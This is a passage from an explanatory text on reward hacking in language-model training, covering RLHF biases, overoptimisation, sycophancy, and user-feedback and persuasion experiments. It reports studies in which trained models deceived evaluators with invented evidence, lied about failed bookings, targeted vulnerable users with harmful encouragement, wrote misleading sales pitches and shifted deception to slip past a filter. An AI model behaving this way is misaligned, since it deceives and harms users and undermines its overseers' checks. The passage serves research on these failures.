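A single case can combine several of these faults. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, on real hardware. The score rewarded a strong, steady signal at 25 kilohertz. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was working as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers, and those signals stayed stable for the two milliseconds that the program sampled. A longer sample would have exposed the fluctuation. But if one of those computers had emitted a steady 25-kilohertz signal, the receiver could have scored well on a sample of any length, because the score depended only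 on the output, not on whether the circuit had generated it.

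## Language models: scoring the text itself

A robot's reward for a result depends on the physical world and a sensor, and either can introduce errors. Developers who train a language model to answer questions can avoid both sources of error by scoring the text as soon as the model has written it, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF's reward is action-based because it scores the words themselves, before anyone has acted on them.

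### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, a person marks the better one, and the developers collect many such comparisons.

They then train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and produces a score r(x, y). The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to people's choices:

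P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

If one response scores 1 point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, or about 88% if the gap is 2 points. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 points to every response to one prompt would leave the probabilities the same.

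Finally, the developers train the language model to earn a high average score without drifting far from its starting policy. As in the drawer experiment, β sets the penalty for drifting, and the best policy is the starting policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. A simpler method, best-of-N, leaves the language model unchanged, draws N responses to each prompt, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Raising N therefore has much the same effect as lowering β.

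### What the score leaves out

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe RLHF in its usual single-turn form. The policy receives a prompt from a fixed collection and writes one response, and the reward is a function of those two texts. The prompt may contain a long earlier conversation, but that text is fixed before the model replies.

If a prompt asks how to fix a leaking tap, the response gets the same score whether the user follows the advice, ignores it or makes the leak worse. By the path rule, the model has no instrumental goal to influence the tap, the user's later decisions or the next prompt, because none of them is on the causal path from the response to the score. Single-turn training therefore doesn't reward a model for steering later events. This protection weakens if developers retrain the reward model on feedback from the system's real users,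 because the system's replies can shape their opinions.

Training still rewards the model for text that looks good to the grader, including features that people tend to like for bad reasons. Repair instructions that sound plausible but don't work can outscore sound instructions that read badly, and the score stays the same even if the kitchen later floods.

### Long answers

Length is the best-known of these features. Reward models often learn to score longer answers higher, and training then makes answers longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) warns that the growth in length can be explosive.

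Newer reward models can have the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded correct answer (477 words). A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not it was padded. The oldest model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was padded. The developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and had overcorrected, so these models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

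Developers can also subtract a penalty for length, the text equivalent of a torque penalty. Lamparth and colleagues did this while training a small Llama model, using

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four training runs for each setting. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model writes. The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. But the model also began to express more confidence, and its accuracy fell on factual questions that it had to answer in its own words. On a multiple-choice test its accuracy didn't change. With λ at 0, confidence and accuracy both stayed where they had started, so the penalty was responsible for the shift.

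Fein and colleagues' results suggest why training favoured confident answers. All five of their reward models, including the one Lamparth and colleagues trained against, preferred a wrong answer on its own to the same answer prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure". When only the correct answer had such a preface, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution and prove that a fixed set of test responses can't reveal it, even if someone knows the true quality of every response in the set. A successful repair and a harmful one can get identical results on that set, because the damage appears only in the new responses that the retrained policy writes. The general accuracy test in the drawer experiment had the same problem. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported enough to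 rule out substitution.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Even a reward model with no known bias is only an estimate, and optimising hard against it exploits its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge every response would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised responses against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

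The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers described the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and on the method. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, so the whole gain is lost at four times the KL divergence that gives the best score. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using N up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it at N up to 60,000.

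Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was about the same with the drift penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting those methods for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

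Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much extra comparisons are worth. In their mathematical model, the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy trained on M comparisons with a drift allowance of K can improve average quality by at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, K or the logarithm, sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise the limit and risks overoptimisation, so the allowance should grow only as fast as the logarithm of M.

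They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score closely followed the square root of log M. If the gain were proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 40%. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or the square root of M. But for the smallest proxy, log M fits about as well as the square root of log M.

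### Convincing the evaluators

The gold model in these experiments defined what counted as good, so it could not be wrong. Human evaluators make mistakes, and a policy might learn to exploit those in addition to the reward model's. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

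For the story questions, one reward model was trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and another on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest available tests, since people checking such programs tended to write only a few simple tests. The researchers then paid 35 readers and 10 student programmers to judge answers from before and after training. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

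| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | All judgements in error, before | All judgements in error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

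Training raised people's approval rate by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, but barely changed the share of answers that were correct. On the story questions, the model learned to invent more convincing quotations and statistics and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read than before and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain their extra errors.

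The experiment had serious flaws, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither reward model received the story, so neither could assess whether an answer was correct. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens, and in about 86 to 88% of cases that excerpt didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the policy could hardly learn to answer correctly. When they repeated the training, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

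Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward version with a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full story for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. They had the computing budget to repair only one of the three set-ups, and they didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, roughly a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, and a limit on output length may have led the model to write dense, unreadable code.

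Wen and colleagues' percentages are therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. Together, the two studies support the narrower conclusion that scoring text rewards correctness only when the grader can check for it. Wen told Chandna and colleagues that the judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. But people often rate answers they can't check, so the flawed set-up resembles some real ones.

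### Agreeing with the user

A response can also look good by telling users that they are right. Sycophancy, in the sense that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, is agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed. They work out when training makes it more common. Under the exponential formula, the odds of agreeing are multiplied by

(average of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses) / (average of exp(r/β) over correcting responses)

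Agreement becomes more common if this ratio is above 1. When β is large, training changes the policy only slightly, so comparing the two groups' average scores is enough. The next table assumes that every agreeing response differs from every correction by the same amount.

| Agreement before training | Score of agreeing responses | Agreement after, β = 1 | Agreement after, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
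| 20% | 0.5 higher | 29% | 65% |
| 20% | 0.5 lower | 13% | 3% |
| 1% | 0.5 higher | 1.6% | 6.9% |

If a model almost never agrees with falsehoods, training has few such responses to reinforce. In practice, scores also vary among both agreeing and non-agreeing responses. Even if agreeing responses score lower on average, a few with exceptionally high scores can lead strong optimization to favor agreement.

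The gap in scores comes from the people who made the comparisons, but a majority in favour of agreement isn't enough to create it, because a few corrections that people overwhelmingly prefer can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. The gap depends on the average log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that the agreeing response wins. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine of ten equally common kinds of pairing and 1% of the time in the tenth. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) = −0.09, so the reward model will score corrections slightly higher on average.

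Shapira and colleagues tested how often the gap favours agreement in practice. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They generated 64 responses to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

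The researchers had instructed a model to agree or disagree, so these weren't responses it would have chosen freely. The measured gaps still predicted the effect of applying best-of-N to a different model's ordinary responses. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

Fein and colleagues found similar rates using a stricter selection of questions. They kept only those on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when no user had expressed an opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured it in 24 to 63% of cases. The oldest model had the highest rate, but a newer one reached 58%. Removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activity had reduced the biases about length and hedging, but it didn't work here because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

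Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any response that endorses a false belief. In the first row of the table, a deduction of 0.5 would hold agreement at 20%. They derive the smallest deduction that prevents agreement from increasing, but haven't tested it in training. The method also needs a program that reliably recognises agreement, including implied agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes too.

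### Checking against an answer key

Developers can often train models on mathematics without using human preferences. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes the rule-based rewards used to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which check whether the answer is accurate and whether the response follows the required format. An accuracy rule gives 1 if the final answer matches the stored one and 0 otherwise. Like a reward model, the rule scores only the text, so the model still has no reason to influence anything that happens afterwards. But a persuasive response with the wrong final answer still gets 0.

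When the reward depends on correctness, a wrong answer earns nothing, however long, confident or agreeable it is. There is some evidence that this matters. Wen and colleagues trained another version of their model on true correctness, and it gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when it was wrong. Shapira and colleagues point out that if this kind of reward favours agreement over truth, the designer has specified it badly, whereas a reward model that does so may be accurately reproducing people's preferences.

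Scoring with an answer key checks only the final answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets full marks for 1/4, though the same method wrongly turns 12/24 into 1/4. Over many problems, this method earns less than a sound one, so training discourages it. But a model can also reach the right answer in some other way and invent a derivation for it, which training doesn't discourage because the invention doesn't lower the reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can earn the same reward. Guessing also earns marks when there are few options, since a model that always answers B to two-option questions gets half of them right if the correct letters are evenly split. Marking each step of the reasoning can catch some of these cases, but it requires a grader that can judge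 steps.

Answer keys don't stop responses from growing longer either, although the cause is different. Length itself earns no reward, but more reasoning can slightly raise the chance of a correct answer, and the reward doesn't penalise the extra tokens. If a length penalty is added, a short wrong answer may score higher than a long correct one, much as standing still can score higher than walking. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.12 per 100 tokens, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while a wrong answer of 100 tokens scores −0.12.

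Li and colleagues divide the reward instead:

reward = R / (1 + α × length / average length)

Here R is the original reward, which ranges from 0 to 1; α sets the strength of the correction; and the average length is taken over a group of responses to the same prompt. A wrong answer earns zero at any length, so brevity helps only if the answer is right. The average length rises on hard problems, which lets the model reason at greater length. The methods were compared on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

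| Training method | Score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key alone | 41.0 | 12,885 |
| Responses cut off at about 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 |
| Responses cut off at about 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 |
| Reward divided according to length | 44.0 | 8,760 |

Dividing the reward cut the average length by about a third without lowering the score. The fixed limits saved more tokens but lowered the score by 6 to 9 points, so some of the extra length was reasoning the model needed on hard problems.

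## Language models: scoring the effect on the reader

A reward model scores instructions for a leaking tap before anyone has picked up a spanner. Developers can instead wait until the reader does something, such as giving the reply a thumbs-up, buying the washer it recommends, coming back the next day or reporting that the tap still leaks. The reward then depends on a person as well as on the text:

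reply → reader's beliefs → reader's action → state of the tap → reader's report → reward

When a language model is rewarded for its reply's effect on the reader, influencing anything between the reply and the measurement can become an instrumental goal. If the reader asks how to fix a leaking tap, rewarding an instant thumbs-up gives the model reason to please the reader, even if the tap keeps leaking. Rewarding the reader's later report on the tap gives the model reason to get it fixed, but also to convince the reader that every tap drips a little.

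### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Companies like user feedback because it costs almost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns from it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by language models. After each round, they trained it to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

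| Setting | What earns a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a temptation, such as drug use | Support for giving in | To encourage the habit |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
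| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking lies didn't require unusually gullible users, because no user could see that the tool had failed. The temptation setting is less realistic if everyone rewards encouragement, since many people would prefer an honest warning. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in that setting into two groups. "Gameable" users rated harmful encouragement highly, while the others gave high ratings to sound advice. The chatbot also saw a short profile of each user, with hints that the gameable ones were gullible or dependent on it.

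Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to advise everyone else properly. Suppose a good rating is worth 1 and each group gives one only for the reply it prefers. Giving everyone sound advice then earns 0.98 on average, encouraging everyone earns 0.02, and giving each group its preferred reply earns 1. Targeting adds only 0.02 to the average, but it raises the reward for a gameable user from 0 to 1. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no gameable users.

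The targeting persisted when the profiles didn't say that these users were gullible. Paid raters are harder to target, as Williams and colleagues point out, because a model usually knows nothing about the particular rater who will judge it. It can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. A chatbot's user, by contrast, may have just told the model about their worries and what they hope to hear.

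### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's results on some public safety tests, which could have given a developer false confidence.

Using another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting it changed the form of the deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York given the weather. The filter had more trouble recognising this as harmful. In the temptation and politics settings, the filter caught most of the obvious cases, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline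 conversations that passed.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores matched the original model's. The chatbot's private reasoning was also an unreliable check, because the chatbot nearly always justified the harmful advice there as good for the user.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens repeated three of the four settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users, then correlated this gap with model size.

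| Setting | Correlation between size and targeting |
|---|---|
| Temptation | −0.84 |
| Advice on a first harmful act | +0.81 |
| Politics | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer only in the temptation setting. There, the instructions cast the model as a life coach and explicitly described the user's vulnerability. In the other two settings, the model was a general assistant and had to infer from the user's writing style what the user wanted to hear. Further experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to features like these. The simulated users also responded to tone and personal attention, so a model could earn a high rating without being harmful. In the temptation setting, larger models earned high ratings with replies that were much less harmful.

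The training method also matters. Williams and colleagues picked the best and worst of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, a method that mostly reinforces behaviour the model already shows fairly often. A model that seldom produces harmful replies therefore has some protection, but it lost this when the training data didn't come from its own replies.

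### The GPT-4o update

All the users in these experiments were simulated. The best-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

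The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said the ratings probably made the shift worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies, but it didn't separate the ratings' effect from that of the other changes.

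OpenAI had tried the update on a small share of users before releasing it, and those users seemed to like it. But the trial measured ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably do well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. It has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when such trials look good.

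In Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would receive a heart, as about 1 in 1,000 did. They then added this prediction to the chatbot's rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3). Real users gave 9.7% more hearts when the prediction had a weight of 0.1, and 28% more when it had a weight of 0.3. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the larger weight reduced helpfulness further. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and strong optimisation for hearts taught the chatbot to sign off repeatedly with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

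Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, found the same bias in thumbs-up ratings of Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question before it, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups scored long answers higher than useful questions. The researchers concluded that these signals were unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only to help select training examples.

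They also saw overoptimisation with real people. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the twelfth version of the chatbot higher in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65%. But in a live test, a measure of active users' engagement with the chatbot fell by 2.9%.

### Winning customers, votes and attention

A company may care more about what readers do than about their ratings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social-media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between two messages. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the winner. In a second version, the model also learned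 to predict the audience's comments.

The next table shows the results of the second version. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over the original model. The last two columns show how often another language model, GPT-4o, found false or misleading claims in the messages.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Deceptive messages, before | Deceptive messages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
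| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's posts, which became more popular and less deceptive. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts also increased for both models.

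The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. That is a serious change, but about 95% of the posts still contained no detected disinformation. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3% gain, Llama's misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.41%, or roughly one more per thousand.

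The sales gain carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. In one example from El and Zou, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The simulated customers saw only the competing pitches and never received a product, so they couldn't check the claim. A reward for the sale reflects the customer's decision but not whether the customer was later glad of it.

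### One television, rated twice

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its measurement further along the path from the model's output to its effects. In the main experiment, a shop assistant chatbot knows the features of three products, and the customer has to ask about them. The customer's utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails their requirement. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

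Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. Television A has 4K and costs $1,000, while B and C have 8K and cost $1,500 and $1,850 respectively. The utilities below follow from the rule, but the ratings, out of 5, are invented for illustration. A buyer finds out whether the television has 8K before giving the delayed rating.

| The chatbot's reply | Purchase | Utility | Immediate rating | Delayed rating |
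|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A has 8K" (false) | A | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| "B is the cheapest with 8K" | B | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| "C has 8K", without mentioning B | C | 0.81 | 3 | 3 |
| "None of them has 8K" (false) | None | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If all four replies are equally likely at first, the average utility is 0.20. According to the exponential formula for the best policy, with β = 1, training on the immediate rating would raise the false bargain to 64% of replies and lower the average utility to −0.34. Training on the delayed rating would instead raise the honest recommendation to 64%, lower the false bargain to 3% and raise the average utility to 0.80.

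The average stays below 1 because two kinds of bad advice go unnoticed. The buyer of C never learns that B was cheaper, and the customer who bought nothing never learns that B would have been suitable. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the rater received all the information about the outcome.

They didn't wait for real deliveries. A language model played the customer, and after the purchase it simulated what the customer would discover. Liang and colleagues describe the difference between the two ratings in terms of expected utility:

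immediate rating: utility averaged over what the customer believes after the conversation

delayed rating: utility averaged over what the simulator predicts, without reference to the conversation

The chatbot can change the customer's beliefs by lying about television A, but its lies can't change the simulated television as long as the simulator doesn't take the chatbot's claims as facts. An inaccurate simulator makes the rating noisier, but it doesn't give the chatbot a reason to lie.

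In simulation, Llama-2-7B had an average true utility of −0.71 after training on immediate ratings, even though its ratings were close to the maximum. After training on delayed ratings, it averaged +0.18. The average was still +0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, in place of a model ten times larger.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop in an imaginary store with help from a different model, Llama-3-8B, trained in one of the two ways.

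| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, though one led people to regret their decisions far more often. The study covers simple purchases with a single clear requirement. The consequences of advice about a career or an illness are much harder to simulate, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex situations would need other forms of simulation.

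### When waiting helps

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the update, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Liang and colleagues offer some mathematical support for this. Suppose a rater sees N further steps of what happens after the conversation. The utility difference between two policies, as judged from those steps, differs from the true difference by at most

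γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount rate. If γ is 0.9 and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the possible error is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.38 after 30. By this argument a longer wait is always better. But the argument treats the customer's preferences as fixed, and a conversation can change them. A chatbot could tell the buyer of television A that nobody can see the difference between 4K and 8K. The delayed rating might then stay high, because the buyer no longer minds.

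Waiting therefore helps most when it reveals a fact that the model's words can't change, and when the person still judges that fact by their original standard. The wait also has to be long enough for the harm to appear. In Williams and colleagues' setting about first harmful acts, the simulated users gave some of their feedback after acting on the advice. They had enjoyed the experience, and any damage would have come later, so their delayed feedback rewarded the chatbot for persuading them. In the booking setting, if the chatbot talks a user out of a trip, the user may never discover that the tool failed, however long the developers wait.

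Waiting can also make the reward too weak to learn from. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied whether users return to Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where the lead authors work. They trained a model to predict users' later behaviour, including return visits. In simulated conversations, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted value. Predicted return visits barely differed between candidates, and choosing replies by them raised estimated retention by only 0.78 percentage points. Choosing by a weighted mix of 26 signals, including insight, appreciation and complaints, raised it by 1.54 points.

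Rewarding agreement from the user did nearly as well by itself, at 1.47 points, but the simulated users then wrote 2.4 fewer words per message and expressed less distress. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as people confiding less rather than feeling better. A developer who looked only at retention and distress would have seen both appear to improve.

They judged the agreement-only version too risky for real users and released a chatbot trained on the mix. In a live test with about 6,700 people in each group, the chatbot raised the share who returned after seven days by 2.60 percentage points. Users also expressed more positive feelings and more insight. The test didn't measure changes in symptoms, because too few people complete the necessary questionnaires, so the extra visits could have come both from people who were recovering and from people who were growing dependent on the chatbot.

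## Tool-using agents: rewarding calls, steps and effort

A chatbot can recommend a washer for a leaking tap, but an agent with tools can also look up the part, compare prices and place the order. Developers often score each of these actions without waiting to learn whether the right washer arrives. They do this because an agent may seldom succeed at a long task, and it is hard to tell from the outcome which actions were good.

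### The agent loop

A tool-using agent is a language model run in a loop. On each turn, the model reads the task, a description of each tool and a record of everything so far, then writes text. If the text contains a tool call, a surrounding program extracts the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool and adds the result to the record. The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit on turns or text.

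On its first turn, the bug-fixing agent might write that the fault is probably in the leap-year code, then call a search tool, which returns three file names. It then opens a file, edits a line and runs the tests. If a test fails, it may search again. A malformed call usually produces an error message and wastes a turn. Each pass through the loop counts as one step.

### Twenty steps and one reward

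Suppose a task requires 20 steps to all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability 0.9. The chance of completing the task is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An agent rewarded only for completion receives no reward in the other 88% of attempts. Yet if it continues to the end after a mistake, a failed attempt contains nearly 18 successful steps on average. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve credit or blame for the outcome.

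The agent-training studies in this section all build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes everything the agent wrote in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, every step of the success gets an advantage of about +2.5 and every step of each failure gets −0.35, including the good steps. Over many groups, training still favors good steps because they appear more often in successes. But with a 12% success rate, about 35% of groups of eight contain no success. The rewards in such a group are all equal, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from it.

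Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, measured how much good and bad steps mix by having a language model judge every step of an untrained video-editing agent. On the longest kind of task, which averaged 87 steps, the judge rated 17% of steps positive and 36% negative. On three shorter kinds, it rated 43 to 55% positive and only 9 to 12% negative. Training on the final result alone helped least on the longest tasks, as expected given the credit-assignment problem, though those tasks also differ in other ways.

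### What designers reward along the way

| Reward | Typical rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct format | A malformed call ends the attempt with −1 | Calls that the program cannot run |
| Number of calls | 0.1 per call, up to 1 | An agent that gives up on a tool too soon |
| Match to a reference | The share of a stored list of calls that the agent made | Wrong tools, missing steps or steps in the wrong order |
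| Judged steps | A score for each step from another language model | A final reward that doesn't show which step mattered |

Rewards for calls, steps and effort depend mainly on the agent's actions, but some also depend on how the world responds. A check on whether a call is valid may include whether it ran without an error. A judge usually sees the tool's reply as well as the call, whereas approval scores are given before anyone has seen the consequences.

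### Step scores in mathematics

Researchers first compared scoring each step with scoring only the final answer in written mathematics, where a step is a line of working. They call scoring each line "process supervision" and scoring only the answer "outcome supervision". Both score text the model wrote, so both are action-based.

Uesato and co-authors at DeepMind (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, trained models on primary-school maths problems. Marking only the final answer led to about the same number of wrong answers as marking the steps and needed less human labelling, but more of the right answers were reached through faulty reasoning. Their best methods reduced the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from a previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

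Lightman and co-authors at OpenAI moved on to competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People marked about 800,000 solution steps, and the researchers trained a scoring model on the marks. They then used it to pick the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. Its picks were correct on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a scoring model trained on final answers. But the model that wrote the solutions was never trained on the scores, so it could not learn to exploit them.

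DeepSeek did face that danger when it trained R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and it decided against learned step scores. Its 2025 report on the model explained that general reasoning is hard to divide into clear steps, that automatic marking was unreliable and human marking didn't scale, and that a learned scorer leads to reward hacking and then needs retraining. DeepSeek acknowledged that such scorers are good at ranking finished answers.

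The first two objections are weaker for tool-using agents, but the third still applies. A tool call is a clearer unit than a line of reasoning, and the tool's reply gives a judge some evidence about whether the call was useful.

### Better steps, worse trailers

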